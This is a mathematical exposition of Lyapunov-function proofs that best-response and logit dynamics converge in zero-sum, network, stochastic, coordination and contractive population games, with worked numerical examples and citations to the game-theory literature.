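Suppose play starts at (0.8, 0.4), where V is 1.2. The first player's best response is 1 and the second's is −1, so p rises at rate 0.2 and q falls at rate 1.4. V therefore falls at rate 1.2, equal to its current value. At time 0.34 the path crosses the line q = 0 at p = 0.86. The first player's best response is now −1, so the path turns toward the corner (−1, −1). At time 0.96 it crosses p = 0 at q = −0.46 and turns again. V equals 1.2·e^−t along the whole path, so by t = 3 it is about 0.06.

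The path spirals inward along straight segments, and the turns get quicker. Between one axis crossing and the next, 1/V rises by exactly 1, which takes ln(1 + V) units of time, where V is the value at the earlier crossing. By t = 3 the path has crossed an axis 16 times, making four full turns, and it never reaches the centre in finite time. The squared distance to the centre would not have worked here either, because it can increase. At (0.5, 0.1), half the squared distance grows at rate 0.14, while V falls at rate 0.6.

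### Why V falls

Hofbauer and Sorin proved that V decreases this way in every such game. Suppose that at time t the first player is moving toward the best response a and the second player toward the best response b, so that x′ = a − x and y′ = b − y.

The first step is to find the rate of change of M(y) at time t. Suppose a is a fixed action that is a best response at time t. Since M is a maximum, M(y(s)) is at least U(a, y(s)) at nearby times s, and the two are equal at s = t because a is a best response then. Their difference has its minimum at s = t, so its derivative there is zero. M therefore changes at the same rate at time t as U(a, y) with a held fixed, and the change in the best response contributes nothing, a result known as the envelope theorem.

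The second step is the tangent argument from potential games, with the sign reversed because U(a, ·) is convex in y:

dM/dt ≤ U(a, b) − U(a, y) = U(a, b) − M(y).

The same argument for m, with concavity in x, gives

dm/dt ≥ U(a, b) − U(x, b) = U(a, b) − m(x).

Subtracting, the unknown term U(a, b) cancels, and

dV/dt ≤ −M(y) + m(x) = −V.

U(a, b) is the payoff if both players switched fully to their best responses. It cancels because one player's gain is the other's loss. When U is linear in each argument, as in every finite zero-sum game, the tangents are exact and both inequalities become equalities, so V(t) = e^−t·V(0).

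Curvature only makes V fall faster. Let U = pq − p²/2, which gives the first player a quadratic cost in matching pennies. (The second player receives that cost, which does not affect the second player's incentives.) Then V = q²/2 + p²/2 + |p|, and

dV/dt = −V − ½(p′)².

The extra term is the gap between the parabola and its tangent.

The envelope step needs M(y(t)) to be differentiable at almost every time. This could fail because U may have kinks and because a convex function can become infinitely steep at the edge of its domain. Hofbauer and Sorin handle the edge by observing that a path can leave a face of the strategy set but cannot reach a new one in finite time, since a coordinate measuring the distance from a face shrinks no faster than e^−t. Except at finitely many times, the path therefore runs inside a face, where convex functions have bounded slopes.

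### The attractor and the minimax theorem

The inequality holds for every solution, whichever tied best responses the players choose. V is continuous on a compact set, so it has a maximum K, and every path has V ≤ ε after ln(K/ε) units of time. Because V is zero only at the saddle points, a small V means that the profile is close to one of them. If a path exists for all past time, its V at any moment is at most e^−t·K for every t ≥ 0, so V is zero and the path stays in the set of saddle points. This set is therefore a global attractor and the largest invariant set.

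Both players are indifferent at the mixed equilibrium in matching pennies, as they are in the coordination game. But in matching pennies a path that starts at the equilibrium cannot leave, because V must stay at 0 and is 0 only there. If a game has several saddle points, a path may move among them. For example, when U is constant, every profile is a saddle point and a path can keep moving forever.

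Nothing in the proof assumes that a saddle point exists. In general, the smallest value of V is

min over y of M(y) − max over x of m(x),

the difference between what the second player can guarantee not to exceed and what the first can guarantee to get. John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 states that this difference is zero. Best-response dynamics has a solution from every starting point, V tends to zero along it, and so the minimum of V is zero. Compactness ensures that some profile attains it. Sorin compares this argument to a proof that George Brown and von Neumann published in 1950, which used a different differential equation.

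### From Brown to Hofbauer and Sorin

Hofbauer (2000), in *From Nash and Brown to Maynard Smith*, traces the first game dynamics to Brown, who devised them around 1950 to compute equilibrium strategies in zero-sum games. Brown's continuous-time process, published in 1949 and 1951, is best-response dynamics on a different time scale, and the 1951 paper already contained a version of the theorem for finite games. *Continuous fictitious play in zero-sum games* describes Brown's arguments as heuristic and cites Christopher Harris's 1998 paper as the standard reference for a formal proof. Hofbauer had proved the result for finite games in a 1995 preprint. The 2006 theorem extended it from linear to concave-convex payoffs.

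### Weights for rescaled zero-sum games

Many games are not zero-sum as written but have the same best responses as a zero-sum game. Suppose that there are positive constants r₁ and r₂ such that r₁u₁ + r₂u₂ becomes zero after adding to each player's payoff a term that depends only on the other player's strategy. Such terms don't affect regret, and multiplying a payoff by r multiplies the regret by r. The right function is therefore

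V = r₁·(first player's regret) + r₂·(second player's regret),

and it falls at least as fast as before.

The weights are necessary when the players have different amounts at stake. Suppose the payoffs are 4pq and −pq. At (p, q) = (−0.5, 0.1), both players move toward 1, and the unweighted sum of regrets rises at rate 3. With weights 1 and 4, the sum is V = 4(|p| + |q|) = 2.4, and it falls at rate 2.4 because the payoffs at the pair of best responses, 4 and −1, cancel only after weighting.

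Contests are a natural source of such games. Two rivals compete for a prize worth v₁ to one and v₂ to the other. Each pays the cost of their own effort, and their chances of winning add up to 1. *Fictitious Play in Networks* (Ewerhart and Valkanova, 2019) describes how to turn a contest with equal valuations into a zero-sum game by giving each player a subsidy equal to the rival's cost. Players cannot influence their own subsidy, so their best responses don't change, and the total payoff becomes constant. If the valuations differ, one first divides each player's payoff by that player's valuation, so the weights are 1/v₁ and 1/v₂.

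### Networks, and contests with many players

Ewerhart and Valkanova studied games with many players on a network, where each link is a finite two-player game and a player's payoff is the sum of their payoffs across all their links. A player may have to use the same strategy against every neighbour, or divide a limited budget among them, like a defender guarding several sites. All the players' payoffs must add up to zero, but the individual two-player games need not be zero-sum.

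The Lyapunov function is the sum of all regrets. Since payoffs add up to zero, it equals the sum of the best payoffs available to each player:

V(x) = Σ_i max over z of u_i(z, x_−i).

Let a_i be the best response toward which player i moves. By the envelope theorem, the i-th term changes at the rate at which u_i(a_i, x_−i) changes as the others move toward a_−i. On a network, u_i is a sum of terms, each involving one neighbour's strategy linearly, so this rate is u_i(a) − u_i(a_i, x_−i). The players' payoffs at a sum to zero, so adding these rates over all players gives dV/dt = −V.

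Ewerhart and Valkanova found that the rate does not depend on the size of the network. But the guarantee for each player is weaker in a larger network, because V is the sum of all players' regrets. If each of n players starts with a regret of at most 1, the bound guarantees that every regret is at most 0.01 after ln(100n) units of time, which is about 6.9 for ten players and 11.5 for a thousand.

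With more than two players, the proof still works if each u_i is convex, not necessarily linear, in the other players' strategies taken together. Player i's best-response payoff then changes at a rate of at most u_i(a) − u_i(a_i, x_−i), so dV/dt ≤ −V still holds.

The sum of regrets works for Tullock contests, in which a player who makes effort x_i wins a prize with probability x_i divided by the total effort. These contests model lobbying and competition among blockchain miners. Elkind, Ghosh and Goldberg (2024) proved that best-response dynamics converges to the unique equilibrium when costs are convex, and the sum of regrets gives one way to see why. With n players, divide each player's payoff by their valuation of the prize, add 1/(n − 1) of every rival's scaled cost, and subtract 1/n. The payoffs now sum to zero, and best responses are unchanged. For a fixed effort of one's own, the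 chance of winning is a convex function of the rivals' total effort, and the added costs are convex too. So the sum of regrets, each divided by the player's valuation, falls at least as fast as e^−t. At least two players must start with positive effort, because the chance of winning is discontinuous at zero total effort.

### Where the weights run out

On a network of conflicts, players may value the prizes differently, and one player may need different weights for different links. The weights of two linked players i and j must satisfy r_i·v_ij = r_j·v_ji, where v_ij and v_ji are their valuations. On a network without closed loops, the outward construction used for the squared distance always finds such weights. Ewerhart and Valkanova proved convergence for all such networks.

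Their counterexample on a triangle shows how a loop can rule out such weights. Each player values a win against the next player at 6 and against the previous player at 3, so each player's weight would have to be twice the previous player's. After one trip round the triangle, the first player's weight would have to be eight times itself.

Each player chooses one effort level, low or high, to use against both rivals. High effort lowers a player's payoff by 1 per rival. Players with equal effort are equally likely to win. High effort wins with probability ¾ against a next player who chooses low, and low effort wins with probability ⅓ against a next player who chooses high. A player gains from high effort exactly when the previous player's probability of high effort is more than twice the next player's. In the only equilibrium, everyone chooses low effort.

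When the three players choose high effort with probabilities (2/7, 4/7, 1/7), high effort is a best response for the third player and low effort is a best response for the other two, so the path heads toward (0, 0, 1). After ln 2 units of time it reaches (1/7, 2/7, 4/7), the same state with the roles shifted by one player. The path continues this way forever, tracing a triangle every 2.1 units of time. On each side of the triangle, the player who chooses high effort is indifferent between high and low effort, so other solutions exist from the same starting point, but this one is enough to rule out global convergence.

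### Three players whose payoffs add up to zero

Best-response dynamics need not converge in zero-sum games with more than two players. Any two-player game becomes a three-player zero-sum game if we add a player who has only one strategy and receives minus the sum of the other two payoffs. This third player doesn't change the others' incentives. Ewerhart and Valkanova apply this construction to a game that Lloyd Shapley published in 1964, in which two players with three strategies each can cycle forever without reaching equilibrium.

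The convexity step fails because the bystander's payoff contains products of the first player's probabilities and the second player's, so it is linear in each player's strategy but not in the two together. When both players move at once, the slope no longer bounds the change. In the coordination game with a bystander added, suppose both players start with the probability of Left just above ½ and move toward Left. The sum of regrets, V, rises from nearly 0 to ¼ when both choose Left with probability ¾, then falls to 0. The path still converges in this game, which can be proved using the potential.

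### Payoffs with less curvature

The tangent step can also fail in a two-player zero-sum game when payoffs are only quasiconcave, meaning that for every payoff level, the strategies that earn at least that much form a convex set. Such a payoff can be flat far from its peak. Suppose a player chooses x between 0 and 1 and earns x³, whatever the opponent does. At x = 0 the regret is 1, but the payoff has slope zero, so the regret does not start falling at the rate of 1 that the proof requires. Losing this bound matters when the other player's moves are pushing V up at the same time.

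Barron, Goebel and Jensen (2010), in *Best Response Dynamics for Continuous Games*, extended the convergence result to payoffs that are quasiconcave in x and quasiconvex in y. However, as Leslie, Perkins and Xu (2020) point out in *Best-response Dynamics in Zero-sum Stochastic Games*, the theorem concerns a dynamic defined on the concave and convex envelopes of the payoff. The concave envelope of a function is the smallest concave function nowhere below it; for x³ on this interval it is x. Barron and colleagues also gave a counterexample in which the dynamic without envelopes does not converge, so quasiconcavity alone cannot replace concavity in Hofbauer and Sorin's theorem.

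### Stochastic games

In a stochastic game, the players' current actions determine both their current payoffs and the probability of moving to each possible state next. Lloyd Shapley introduced these games in 1953 and proved that the discounted two-player zero-sum ones have a value in each state and optimal strategies that depend only on the current state.

One cannot simply apply the theorem to such strategies, because payoffs need not be concave in them. Leslie and colleagues give an example with a single player. Action a pays 0 and the player stays put. Action b pays 1, but half the time it leads to a state that pays −4 forever. If the player chooses b with probability ρ and the discount factor is δ, the normalised discounted payoff is

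ρ(1 − 3δ)/(1 − δ + δρ/2).

This is convex in ρ whenever δ is above ⅓. At δ = ½, mixing the two pure strategies equally earns −0.4, less than the average of their payoffs, −⅓.

Leslie and colleagues therefore split the problem by state. The players share an estimate u_s of the future payoff from each state s. In every state they face an auxiliary game, which pays (1 − δ) times today's payoff plus δ times the expected estimate for tomorrow's state. This game is zero-sum and its payoff is linear in each player's strategy, so best-response dynamics suits it. Meanwhile the estimates drift toward the payoffs the players currently expect:

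u_s′ = (expected payoff in the auxiliary game of s − u_s)/t.

The division by t makes the estimates move ever more slowly. Let V_s be the sum of regrets in state s. If no estimate moves faster than ε, the payoffs of the auxiliary game change at a rate of at most δε. That can raise M and lower m by at most δε each, so

dV_s/dt ≤ −V_s + 2δε.

V_s need not always decrease, but it eventually stays near or below 2δε, and ε tends to zero. Play in each state therefore comes close to equilibrium in an auxiliary game that changes over time. The values of these games depend on the estimates, but an error in the estimates changes the values by at most δ times the size of the error. The estimates therefore approach the true values, and the strategies approach the optimal ones.

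The theorem also states that the estimates converge at the rate 1/t, but they can converge more slowly. In a game with two states, one paying 0 and the other 1, suppose the players never leave either state. If the estimate for the first state starts at 1, the law gives u = t^−(1−δ). With δ = 0.9, the estimate is still about 0.5 at t = 1000. The convergence result does not depend on this rate.

A common estimate is a strong assumption because it requires the two players to agree about the future. *Fictitious Play in Zero-Sum Stochastic Games* (Sayin, Parise and Ozdaglar, 2020) lets each player keep a separate estimate of their own payoffs and update it independently. The estimated payoffs Q₁ and Q₂ in a state then need not add up to zero, so the auxiliary game may not be zero-sum.

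Let h₁ and h₂ be the best payoffs that the players believe they can get against each other's current strategy. In a zero-sum game, h₁ + h₂ is the sum of regrets. With separate estimates held fixed, it obeys

d(h₁ + h₂)/dt = −(h₁ + h₂) + (Q₁ + Q₂)(a, b),

where the last term is the sum of the estimated payoffs at the two best responses. This is the term that cancelled before, and it can now make the derivative positive. Let D be the largest absolute entry of Q₁ + Q₂. Sayin and colleagues replace the function with

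V = max(0, h₁ + h₂ − λD), with λ slightly above 1.

The extra term is at most D, which is less than λD, so h₁ + h₂ − λD strictly decreases whenever it is nonnegative. Once V reaches 0, it stays there.

With the altered function, V = 0 no longer identifies the equilibria. In matching pennies, suppose each player overestimates their own payoff by 0.1. Then D = 0.2 and h₁ + h₂ = |p| + |q| + 0.2, so with λ = 1.05, V is zero whenever |p| + |q| is at most 0.01. V still establishes that h₁ + h₂ ends up at or below λD, which is enough to show that the disagreement disappears. The true payoffs add up to zero, so each update moves Q₁ + Q₂ toward the discounted average of h₁ + h₂ over the next states. If λγ < 1, where γ is the discount factor, the largest disagreement shrinks toward zero. The auxiliary games therefore become zero-sum in the limit, where V = 0 does identify the equilibria.

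Sayin and colleagues proved that a discrete-time version of this process converges with probability 1, assuming that the players visit every state infinitely often and revise their payoff estimates much more slowly than their beliefs about each other. They also showed that if the true payoffs in a single period add up to as much as d instead of zero, the estimates end up within d(1 + γ)/(γ(1 − γ)²) of the equilibrium values. At γ = 0.9 this bound is about 211 times d, so it is useful only for games that are very nearly zero-sum.

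## Add a strictly concave term to make best responses unique

Most of the technical difficulties in best-response dynamics come from ties between best responses, where the velocity can jump and several solutions can start from the same point. Adding a small strictly concave function to each player's payoff removes these difficulties because each player then always has exactly one best response. The potential and the sum of regrets still work as Lyapunov functions after small corrections.

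### Perturbed best responses

In a finite game, suppose that player i values a mixed strategy z at

f_i(z, x_−i) = u_i(z, x_−i) + ε·v_i(z),

where ε > 0 sets the size of the perturbation. Hofbauer and Hopkins (2004), in *Learning in Perturbed Asymmetric Games*, impose two conditions on v_i. It must be strictly concave, with a negative definite second derivative, and its gradient must grow without limit as any strategy's probability goes to zero.

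The payoff u_i is linear in z, so f_i is strictly concave and has only one maximiser, the perturbed best response. The steepness condition keeps this maximiser away from the edge of the strategy set, because giving a little probability to an unused strategy raises v_i at an unbounded rate, which outweighs any difference in payoffs. The slope of f_i at the maximiser is therefore zero in every allowed direction. Applying the implicit function theorem to this condition shows that the maximiser varies smoothly with the opponents' strategies.

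Strict concavity alone makes the best response unique but not necessarily smooth. In matching pennies, with the same coordinates as before and p and q between −1 and 1, if the first player's payoff is pq − εp²/2, the best response is q/ε until it reaches 1 or −1. It then stays constant, which creates a kink.

With b_i(x_−i) for the perturbed best response, the dynamics become

x_i′ = b_i(x_−i) − x_i, for every player i.

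This is an ordinary differential equation with a smooth right-hand side, so exactly one path starts at each point. Its rest points are the Nash equilibria of the game with payoffs f_i, called perturbed equilibria. Hofbauer points out that John Nash already used a family of smoothed best-response maps in his unpublished 1950 thesis to prove that equilibria exist.

*Evolution in Games with Randomly Disturbed Payoffs* (Hofbauer and Sandholm, 2005) describes the perturbation as a control cost that rises as a mixed strategy approaches a pure one. Under this reading, a player finds it easier to mix two actions evenly than to play one of them with probability 1/999.

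### The logit rule

The most common choice of v_i is entropy, v(z) = −Σ_k z_k·log z_k, which is largest when all strategies are equally likely. Let π_k be the expected payoff of pure strategy k. The player maximises

Σ_k z_k·π_k − ε·Σ_k z_k·log z_k

over probabilities that sum to 1. At the maximum, moving probability from one strategy to another gains nothing, so π_k − ε·(log z_k + 1) has the same value for every k. It follows that log z_k equals π_k/ε plus a constant, and dividing by the total gives

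z_k = e^(π_k/ε) / Σ_j e^(π_j/ε).

This is the logit rule, known in machine learning as softmax. When ε is large, all strategies are almost equally likely, and when ε is small, nearly all the probability goes to the best one. The maximised value is ε·log Σ_j e^(π_j/ε), a smooth function that exceeds the highest payoff by at most ε·log n when there are n strategies.

In matching pennies, heads earns the first player q and tails earns −q. The logit rule gives heads probability 1/(1 + e^(−2q/ε)), which in the coordinate p is p = tanh(q/ε). Since tanh rises smoothly from −1 to 1, with slope 1 at zero, tanh(q/ε) is a smoothed version of the ordinary best response, which jumps at q = 0.

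### The same rules from random payoffs

In Drew Fudenberg and David Kreps's 1993 model, each payoff instead receives a random shock, and the player sees the shocks and picks the pure strategy with the highest total. An observer who knows only the average payoffs sees a mixed strategy. If the shocks are independent and follow the extreme-value distribution, the choice probabilities are exactly the logit ones, as Hofbauer and Sandholm (2001) recall in *Evolution and Learning in Games with Randomly Disturbed Payoffs*. Each shock then has a standard deviation of about 1.28ε, so ε measures the size of the noise.

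Hofbauer and Sandholm (2002), in *On the Global Convergence of Stochastic Fictitious Play*, proved that if the shocks have any strictly positive density that does not depend on the payoffs, and the choice probabilities vary smoothly, then some function v satisfying the conditions above gives the same choice probabilities.

The proof starts from a symmetry. Raising the payoff of strategy j draws choices away from k only in cases where the two are almost tied for first place. Raising the payoff of k draws choices away from j in the same cases, and so at the same rate. The derivatives of the choice probabilities therefore form a symmetric matrix, and the probabilities are the gradient of a single function W(π), which equals the expected payoff of the best choice with its shock included. W is convex. The function

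V(z) = max over π of [z·π − W(π)],

called the Legendre transform of W, is the required cost, so one sets ε·v = −V. Maximising z·π − V(z) gives back the original probabilities.

Some concave perturbations produce choice probabilities that no random payoff shocks can reproduce, because shocks impose more conditions. Suppose strategies j and k both compete with strategy i. Under random shocks, raising j's payoff must reduce i's probability by less if k's payoff has already risen, because k is now chosen in some of the cases where j would have replaced i. Hofbauer and Sandholm showed that for players with four or more strategies, no shocks reproduce the choices that come from v(z) = Σ_k log z_k. They also found that, among rules that choose each strategy in proportion to some increasing function of its own payoff, logit is the only one that either shocks or a concave perturbation can produce.

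The deterministic form is more useful for Lyapunov arguments because it supplies the concave function used in the proofs. Any result that holds for every admissible v also holds for random shocks.

### Zero-sum games

Consider a two-player rescaled zero-sum game with weights r₁ and r₂. The players use mixed strategies x and y and move toward their perturbed best responses a and b. Define player 1's perturbed regret as

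R₁ = f₁(a, y) − f₁(x, y),

and R₂ in the same way. Hofbauer and Hopkins take as their candidate the weighted sum

V = r₁·R₁ + r₂·R₂.

It is never negative and is zero exactly at the perturbed equilibria.

V is also strictly convex. As with ordinary regrets, each player's best available value is convex in the opponent's strategy. The perturbations contribute −ε·r₁·v₁(x) and −ε·r₂·v₂(y), which are strictly convex. In a rescaled zero-sum game, the remaining term, −(r₁u₁ + r₂u₂), is a function linear in x plus a function linear in y. (The preprint prints this term with the wrong sign, which would leave a product of x and y and break the convexity.) A strictly convex function has at most one minimizer. A perturbed equilibrium exists, and V reaches its minimum of zero at every such equilibrium, so the equilibrium is unique.

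It remains to show that V falls. By the envelope theorem, f₁(a, y) changes only through y. The value f₁(x, y) changes both through y and through player 1's own movement toward a. Call the slope of f₁ in that direction s₁. Then

dR₁/dt = −s₁ + I₁, with I₁ = u₁(a, b) − u₁(a, y) − u₁(x, b) + u₁(x, y).

The term I₁ measures how the two players' moves interact. Any part of the payoff that depends on only one player's strategy cancels out of it, so r₁I₁ + r₂I₂ = 0 in a rescaled zero-sum game. Hence

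dV/dt = −r₁s₁ − r₂s₂.

Strict concavity settles the signs. Along the line from x to a, the slope of f₁ strictly decreases and reaches zero at a, its maximum, so it is positive at x unless x already equals a. By the tangent argument s₁ is also at least R₁, and therefore

dV/dt ≤ −V.

Every path therefore converges to the perturbed equilibrium, and V shrinks at least as fast as e^−t. Some perturbations, such as the sum of logarithms, make V infinite at the edge of the strategy set. Convergence still holds, because perturbed best responses stay a fixed distance from the edge, so after one unit of time every path is inside a region where V is bounded.

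In these games, the V built from ordinary regrets already satisfies dV/dt ≤ −V. The perturbation also makes all paths converge to a single point. For example, when payoffs are constant, unperturbed paths can drift forever, but adding entropy sends every path to the profile where each player plays all strategies with equal probability. Hofbauer and Hopkins also prove a converse, that an isolated, fully mixed equilibrium is stable for every admissible perturbation only in rescaled zero-sum games.

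### Logit matching pennies

With the logit rule, matching pennies becomes

p′ = tanh(q/ε) − p, q′ = −tanh(p/ε) − q.

Write h(p) for the entropy of a coin that shows heads with probability (1 + p)/2. The Lyapunov function is

V = ε·log(2·cosh(q/ε)) + ε·log(2·cosh(p/ε)) − ε·h(p) − ε·h(q).

As ε goes to zero, the Lyapunov function approaches |p| + |q|, the sum of ordinary regrets. At (p, q) = (0.8, 0.4), it is about 1.11 when ε = 0.1, compared with 1.2 when ε = 0.

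The only rest point is p = q = 0. There tanh(q/ε) has slope 1/ε, so the linearised flow has rows (−1, 1/ε) and (−1/ε, −1) and eigenvalues

λ = −1 ± i/ε.

The eigenvalues have real part −1 for every ε, and the paths spiral in. Close to the centre, a full turn takes 2πε units of time and multiplies the distance from the centre by e^(−2πε). At ε = 0.1, a turn takes 0.63 units and roughly halves the distance. At ε = 1, a turn cuts the distance about 500-fold, so the spiral is hardly visible. The unperturbed path turns faster and faster as it approaches the centre.

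The squared distance still fails as a Lyapunov function when the noise is small. At (0.5, 0.1) with ε = 0.1, half the squared distance grows at rate 0.02.

### Partnership games

In a rescaled partnership game, r₁u₁ and r₂u₂ both equal one common payoff C(x, y), up to terms that do not affect incentives. The interaction terms now add instead of cancelling, so the sum of perturbed regrets may rise. Hofbauer and Hopkins use the common payoff with the perturbations added:

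U(x, y) = C(x, y) + ε·r₁·v₁(x) + ε·r₂·v₂(y).

As player 1 moves, U changes by r₁ times the change in player 1's perturbed payoff, and similarly for player 2. So

dU/dt = r₁s₁ + r₂s₂,

with the same slopes as before. Each slope is positive unless that player is already at the perturbed best response, which again follows from strict concavity in the player's own strategy. U therefore rises everywhere except at perturbed equilibria. The flow is smooth and the strategy set compact, so LaSalle's principle shows that every path approaches the set of perturbed equilibria.

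This proof does not show that the equilibrium is unique. C contains products of the two players' probabilities, so U need not be jointly concave in x and y, even though each v_i is strictly concave. When ε is large enough for the perturbations to dominate those products, U is strictly concave, and the argument for strictly concave potentials gives a single global attractor.

Hofbauer and Sandholm extended the result to potential games with any number of players, but the zero-sum argument does not extend this way. Hofbauer and Hopkins report that Michel Benaïm and Morris Hirsch found cycles under perturbed best-response dynamics in a three-player version of matching pennies.

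### The noise threshold in a coordination game

Let both players earn 1 if they choose the same side and −1 otherwise, so that each earns pq. The logit dynamics are

p′ = tanh(q/ε) − p, q′ = tanh(p/ε) − q,

and the perturbed potential is U = pq + ε·h(p) + ε·h(q). The second derivative of h(p) is −1/(1 − p²), so U has second derivatives −ε/(1 − p²) and −ε/(1 − q²) and cross-derivative 1. It is strictly concave near a profile if

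ε² > (1 − p²)(1 − q²).

The right-hand side reaches its maximum of 1 at the centre. So for ε > 1, U is strictly concave everywhere, and all paths converge to the even mix p = q = 0.

All rest points lie on the diagonal p = q. If p > q at a rest point, then q = tanh(p/ε) > tanh(q/ε) = p, a contradiction, and the same argument rules out q > p. The rest points are therefore the solutions of m = tanh(m/ε). For ε ≥ 1 the only solution is 0. For ε < 1 the curve y = tanh(m/ε) is steeper than the line y = m at 0 and crosses it again at two points, m* and −m*, so there are three rest points. The value of m* is about 0.53 at ε = 0.9 and 0.96 at ε = 0.5.

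The eigenvalues at the centre are −1 ± 1/ε, so one of them is positive when ε < 1. Only paths that start on the line p = −q then converge to the centre. The sign of p + q doesn't change along a path, so paths that start with p + q > 0 go to (m, m), and those that start with p + q < 0 go to (−m, −m). At ε = 1, every path still converges to the centre, but very slowly. On the diagonal, p′ is about −p³/3, so a path takes about 150 units of time to come within 0.1 of the centre in each coordinate.

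The threshold depends on the size of the payoffs. Multiplying a player's payoff by a constant has the same effect as dividing that player's ε by the same constant. In the version of the game that pays 1 for a match and 0 otherwise, the payoff differences are half as large, so the threshold is ½.

Kianercy and Galstyan (2011), in *Dynamics of Boltzmann Q-Learning in Two-Player Two-Action Games*, found the same critical point for Q-learning, in which players keep a running estimate of each action's payoff and choose by the logit rule. Q-learning follows different paths from logit best-response dynamics but has the same interior rest points.

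Another way to prove uniqueness is to show that the perturbed best-response map is a contraction. Because the slope of tanh is at most 1, the map that sends (p, q) to the players' perturbed best responses multiplies distances by at most 1/ε, so it contracts when ε > 1. Wang (2026), in *Sharp Spectral Thresholds for Logit Fixed Points*, proved the general form of this bound for logit responses to payoffs that are linear in the others' strategies. The standard estimate overstates by a factor of two how far a logit response can move, so in the coordination game it would prove convergence only for ε > 2, while Wang's condition reaches the true threshold of 1.

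The contraction condition does not depend on the sign of the feedback between players, so it also requires ε > 1 in matching pennies, where the regret function proves convergence for every ε. Noise needs to outweigh the feedback only when the feedback reinforces itself.

### What the perturbation costs

The paths converge to a perturbed equilibrium, which is usually not a Nash equilibrium of the original game. Under the logit rule, each player maximises payoff plus ε times entropy. Entropy over n strategies lies between 0 and log n, so the player gives up at most ε·log n in payoff. With two strategies and ε = 0.1, no player can gain more than 0.07 by switching to an ordinary best response.

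The even mix in matching pennies is still the rest point, as it was under the quadratic penalty. Now suppose the first player's payoff is p(q + ½) and the second's is −p(q + ½), so the second player pays the first an extra ½ when the first plays heads and collects ½ when the first plays tails. The Nash equilibrium is then (0, −0.5). The logit rest point is (0.25, −0.24) at ε = 1 and (0.054, −0.495) at ε = 0.1, and its first coordinate is 0.0055 at ε = 0.01.

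In zero-sum games, we can choose ε as small as needed for the required accuracy. The bound dV/dt ≤ −V does not depend on ε, so best-response dynamics keeps this guaranteed rate. Gradient dynamics with a small quadratic penalty, by contrast, slowed down in proportion to the penalty.

The concave term shifts pure equilibria much less. If each player's equilibrium strategy is strictly better than the alternatives, the logit rule gives the alternatives probabilities that shrink exponentially in 1/ε. In the coordination game with ε = 0.25, each player picks the wrong side with probability about 0.0003 at the outer rest points. More generally, Hofbauer and Sandholm proved that if the noise shrinks to zero and the rest points converge, their limit is a Nash equilibrium.

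For mixed equilibria, one must also check whether the nearby rest points remain stable as the perturbation vanishes. *Learnable Mixed Nash Equilibria are Collectively Rational* (2025) shows that, under technical conditions on the perturbation, if players use all their pure best responses at the equilibrium, it is enough to check stability in the smaller game that contains only those strategies.

In coordination games, accuracy and uniqueness conflict. Suppose we add a small bonus to the game above, so that the players earn p(q + 0.1) and q(p + 0.1) and both prefer to meet at Left. At ε = 1.2 the only rest point is p = q = 0.38, where each player chooses Left with probability 0.69. Each earns 0.18 there, but could gain 0.30 by switching fully to Left alone, and would earn 1.1 if both did. *Heterogeneous Noise and Stable Miscoordination* (2023) finds that stable miscoordination among logit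 players requires implausibly high noise if they all have the same noise level, but much less if noise varies across the population.

Lowering the noise improves accuracy but brings back the other equilibria. In the game with the bonus, two more rest points appear on the Right side when ε falls below about 0.73. If the players start near Right with little noise and the noise slowly rises, the rest point they follow disappears at p = q = −0.52, and play moves to the Left side, near 0.87. If the noise then falls, play stays at Left. *Exploration-Exploitation in Multi-Agent Learning* (2020) studies such jumps for Q-learning in potential games, where the potential plus entropy also rises along every path.

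Noise can create rest points that correspond to no Nash equilibrium. Kianercy and Galstyan showed that this happens in some two-action games with a single Nash equilibrium, but only if the players have different noise levels. For example, let the payoffs be p(q + 1.2) and q(p − 0.9). Left is always better for the first player, and the second player prefers Left if the first chooses it more than 95 percent of the time, so the only equilibrium is Left for both. Suppose ε is 0.2 for the first player and 0.02 for the second. If the second player chooses Right, the first gains little from choosing Left and picks Right by mistake 12 percent of the time, which is enough to make Right the better reply for the second player. The dynamics therefore have a stable rest point very close to (0.76, −1).

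In zero-sum games, one can avoid the error for one player at a time. *Asymmetric Perturbation in Solving Bilinear Saddle-Point Optimization* (Abe, Sakamoto and colleagues, 2025) does this by adding a quadratic penalty to only one player's payoff. Suppose the payoffs are p(q + ½) and −p(q + ½), and we subtract μq²/2 from the second player's. Against the first player's best reply, the second player's total loss is |q + ½| + μq²/2. The first term has a kink at q = −½, where its slope jumps from −1 to 1. The penalty's slope there is −μ/2, which is too weak to move the minimum if μ < 2. The second player's strategy is therefore exactly the equilibrium one, while the first player's moves from 0 to μ/2. Solving the game again with the penalty on the first player's payoff instead gives the first player's equilibrium strategy.

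Abe and colleagues proved that the same holds in every finite two-player zero-sum game, as long as μ stays within a limit that depends on the game. They also showed that if the players take gradient steps in turn, their strategies converge exponentially fast to the solution of the penalised game. In a version of rock-paper-scissors where one kind of win counts triple, they set μ to 1.5. Penalising both players led to a point far from equilibrium, while penalising only one led to that player's exact equilibrium strategy.

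## Match the function to the dynamic in population games

A population game describes thousands of players, such as commuters choosing between roads, by the share who use each strategy. Best-response dynamics and several other dynamics converge in contractive games, a large class of population games, but each dynamic needs its own Lyapunov function.

### Contractive games

Suppose a population of total size 1 chooses among n strategies. The state x lists the share x_i that uses each strategy i, and F_i(x) is the payoff to strategy i in that state. The state x is a Nash equilibrium if every strategy in use earns the highest payoff available. Equivalently, (y − x)·F(x) ≤ 0 for every state y.

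Rock-paper-scissors is the standard example. People meet at random in pairs, a win pays w, a loss costs l and a draw pays nothing. The payoffs are

F_R = w·x_S − l·x_P, F_P = w·x_R − l·x_S, F_S = w·x_P − l·x_R,

and the only equilibrium is x* = (⅓, ⅓, ⅓).

Hofbauer and Sandholm (2009), in *Stable Games and their Dynamics*, studied population games in which

(y − x)·(F(y) − F(x)) ≤ 0 for all states x and y.

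They called these stable games, and Sandholm later called them contractive. The inequality has the same form as Rosen's condition with equal weights, but uses strategy payoffs instead of payoff gradients. The game is strictly contractive if the left side is negative whenever x and y differ.

If F has a continuous derivative matrix DF, the game is contractive exactly when z·DF(x)z ≤ 0 for every state x and every vector z whose entries sum to zero. Such a vector describes people switching strategies. In a contractive game, if a few people move from strategy i to strategy j, the payoff to j improves by no more than the payoff to i does. Hofbauer and Sandholm call this property self-defeating externalities.

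In rock-paper-scissors, for z summing to zero,

z·DF(x)z = −½(w − l)·(z_R² + z_P² + z_S²).

The game is therefore contractive exactly when w ≥ l, and strictly contractive when w > l. In the standard game, where w = l, the expression is always zero.

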